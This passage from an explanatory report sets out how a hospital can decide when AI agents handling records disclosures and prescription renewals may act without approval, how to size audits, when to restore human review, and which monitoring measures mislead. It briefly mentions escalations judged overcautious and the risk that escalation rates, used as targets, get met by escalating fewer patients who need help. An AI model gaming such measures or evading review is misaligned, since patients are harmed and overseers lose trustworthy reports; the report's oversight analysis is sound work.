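The hospital should decide in advance what happens after an error. With one error in *n* cases, the upper bound on the error rate is about 4.7/*n*, so the hospital needs about 5,300 cases instead of 3,400. It shouldn't restart the count after each error until it gets a clean run, because even a poor agent will produce one with enough attempts.

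The 3/*n* rule assumes that the reviewed cases resemble future ones, that errors occur independently, and that the agent stays the same. Utah's move to separate drug groups helps with the first assumption, but a group can still be too broad. The agreement's drug list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, a much riskier blood thinner. If the state's groups follow those classes, 250 prescriptions could be mostly for aspirin.

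The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a share *c*, the upper bound rises to 3/(*c* × *n*). For reviewers who catch 35% of errors, finding none in 250 cases is consistent with an error rate of up to 3.4%. Doctronic's reviewers judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered, so they could easily have missed an error caused by something it never asked about.

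A low catch rate also raises the break-even error rate, so the two effects cancel. The number of clean cases needed to show that review no longer pays is

3 × *L* / (*r* + *d*)

whatever the catch rate. With the losses and costs assumed earlier, that is 120 reminders, 3,750 sets of records or 12,000 medication changes. At 30 a day, the medication changes would take more than a year.

An agent can pass this test and still be unsafe. If reviewers catch 13.6% of errors, 3,750 clean approvals are consistent with one misdirected set in 170, or about two a week. The hospital should improve the review or limit what the tool can do instead of just removing the approval step.

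### Auditing a sample

Once the agent handles routine cases on its own, the hospital depends on audits to find errors. Utah's agreements set the size of such audits as a percentage of cases, but an audit's ability to detect errors depends on the number of cases reviewed.

Suppose the agent sends 40 sets of records a day to verified addresses, or 1,200 a month, and staff audit 10% of them. If a software fault raises the error rate to 0.3%, the 120 cases audited each month have only a 30% chance of including an error. Staff would need to audit about 1,000 cases for a 95% chance of finding one, which would take more than eight months. A hospital that can't accept that delay should audit more at first, perhaps every case for the first month, and cut back later.

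Because no patient is waiting, an auditor has time for checks that a reviewer at an approval gate can't make, such as phoning the clinic to ask whether it received the right file. Someone other than the original reviewer should do the audit, and software should pick the cases at random, since staff who choose their own tend to pick easy ones.

Random samples contain few rare cases, so the hospital should draw a second sample from cases it worries about, such as those involving patients with two surnames or clinics new to the agent. It should report the two results separately, because combining them would make the overall error rate look worse than it is, and a change in the share of second-sample cases could look like a change in the agent.

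### Supervising by interruption

People who use agents for a long time tend to stop approving each step. In February 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, based partly on Claude Code sessions. New users let every action run without individual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

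Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving actions beforehand to watching and stepping in. That may well be right, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that go wrong more often. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many bad actions users missed.

Watching an agent and interrupting it when necessary suits programming, where the agent may work for many minutes and the user can usually restore an earlier version of a file. It also suits some hospital work. For example, a doctor can watch an agent draft a long discharge summary and stop it when it starts describing the wrong operation. The error does no harm if the draft stays in her own folder.

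Relying on staff to interrupt the agent doesn't suit disclosures, because an agent sends a file in a second or less. A hospital can let the agent gather and arrange the file without interruption but should keep a check just before it sends anything. Holding outgoing files for ten minutes would give staff a chance to interrupt, but only if someone looks at the queue in that time.

Prescription renewals are in between. After Doctronic's system sends a renewal, a pharmacist can still query it before the patient collects the tablets, and a physician reviewing it the next day can phone the patient. Later review can therefore prevent some of the harm from a bad renewal, but when a psychiatric record has been sent to the wrong person, it mostly helps the hospital identify who was affected.

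### When to restore review

Some events make the earlier evidence a poor predictor of how the agent will perform. Before launch, the hospital should list these events and specify the stage of autonomy to which an action returns after each one.

| Event | Why the old record no longer suffices | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, or new settings for the old one | It describes a different agent | Run saved cases without effect, then approve every action |
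| A new tool | The agent may combine it with old tools in ways nobody has tested | Approve every use of the new tool and any action that relies on its results |
| A changed patient group | Earlier cases don't represent the new patients | Approve every action for the new group |
| A serious error | The same fault may have gone unnoticed before | Stop the tool, search past cases, then approve every action |

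Small adjustments can also change an agent's level of autonomy. After the finding that many escalations were overcautious, a Doctronic founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications. This would probably help patients who wait unnecessarily, but it would also move borderline cases from physicians to the software. The first 250 reviews wouldn't show how the new setting handles those cases, and the agreement anticipates regular updates without restarting the count of reviews after each one.

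In commentary quoted by TechTarget, Stanford health policy scholar Michelle Mello has warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after its adoption and the change gets less scrutiny than the original tool did. A hospital's contract should require the vendor to give notice before any change of model. The hospital should also run a fixed set of test cases every week, in case the vendor makes a change without notice.

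Utah's rules for serious errors differ between pilots. In pilots that start new treatments, a severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure must be reported to the state within 24 hours and automatically returns the system to full physician review. Doctronic's agreement requires the company to report adverse outcomes but has no automatic return, although the state can end the agreement at any time. The automatic rule is better because it protects patients without first requiring agreement on the cause. Oversight is also becoming less dependent on the companies. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported on the change in October.

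The hospital might restore full review at once when an error harms a patient or exposes a specially protected record, and otherwise only when errors exceed the number it expected. Restoring it after every mistake would be excessive, because even at the 0.04% error rate assumed earlier for verified addresses, an agent that sends 40 sets a day makes about six errors a year.

If the agent goes back to needing staff approval for every action, the records office has to find four hours of clerk time that day. A manager who has already assigned those hours to other work will be tempted to leave the agent's autonomy unchanged, so the plan should specify who will do the reviews or which requests staff will send by hand.

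### Measures that can mislead

Five measures show whether the current settings still work, and each can look good for a bad reason.

| Measure | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few refusals | The agent makes few mistakes | Reviewers approve without reading | Plant test cases |
| No errors in audits | The agent is accurate | The sample is small, or auditors see only what the agent saw | Report the upper bound, and phone some recipients |
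| Quick decisions | Requests are clear | Reviewers click through them | Compare times for simple and complicated requests |
| Few expired requests | Enough reviewers are on duty | Someone lengthened the deadline, or reviewers rush to meet it | Check the age of the oldest request and the catch rate |
| Little emergency access | The normal route is fast enough | Staff borrow passwords or give up | Ask staff, and look for shared logins |

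The refusal rate, the share of an agent's requests that reviewers reject, is probably the most misleading measure for deciding whether to change the agent's autonomy. Suppose one hospital's agent makes errors in 0.3% of its requests and reviewers catch them all, while another's makes errors in 3% and reviewers catch a tenth of them. Both hospitals have a refusal rate of 0.3%, but the second lets through 27 bad actions in every 1,000 requests.

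A higher refusal rate can be a good sign. Doctronic's physicians queried 9% of the renewals they saw, which at least suggests they were reading them. But they also knew the state was watching, so reviewers at a hospital might be less careful once that kind of attention fades.

Measures such as the escalation rate become less reliable when they are used as targets. If managers reward a low escalation rate, the easiest way to achieve it is to escalate fewer patients who need help. Utah says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. Similarly, a hospital should avoid paying a vendor by the number of cases its agent completes alone.

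Changes in two measures are often more informative together than separately. If expired requests fall in the same month that emergency access doubles, doctors may have stopped asking reviewers for approval, and the drop probably isn't due to faster reviews.
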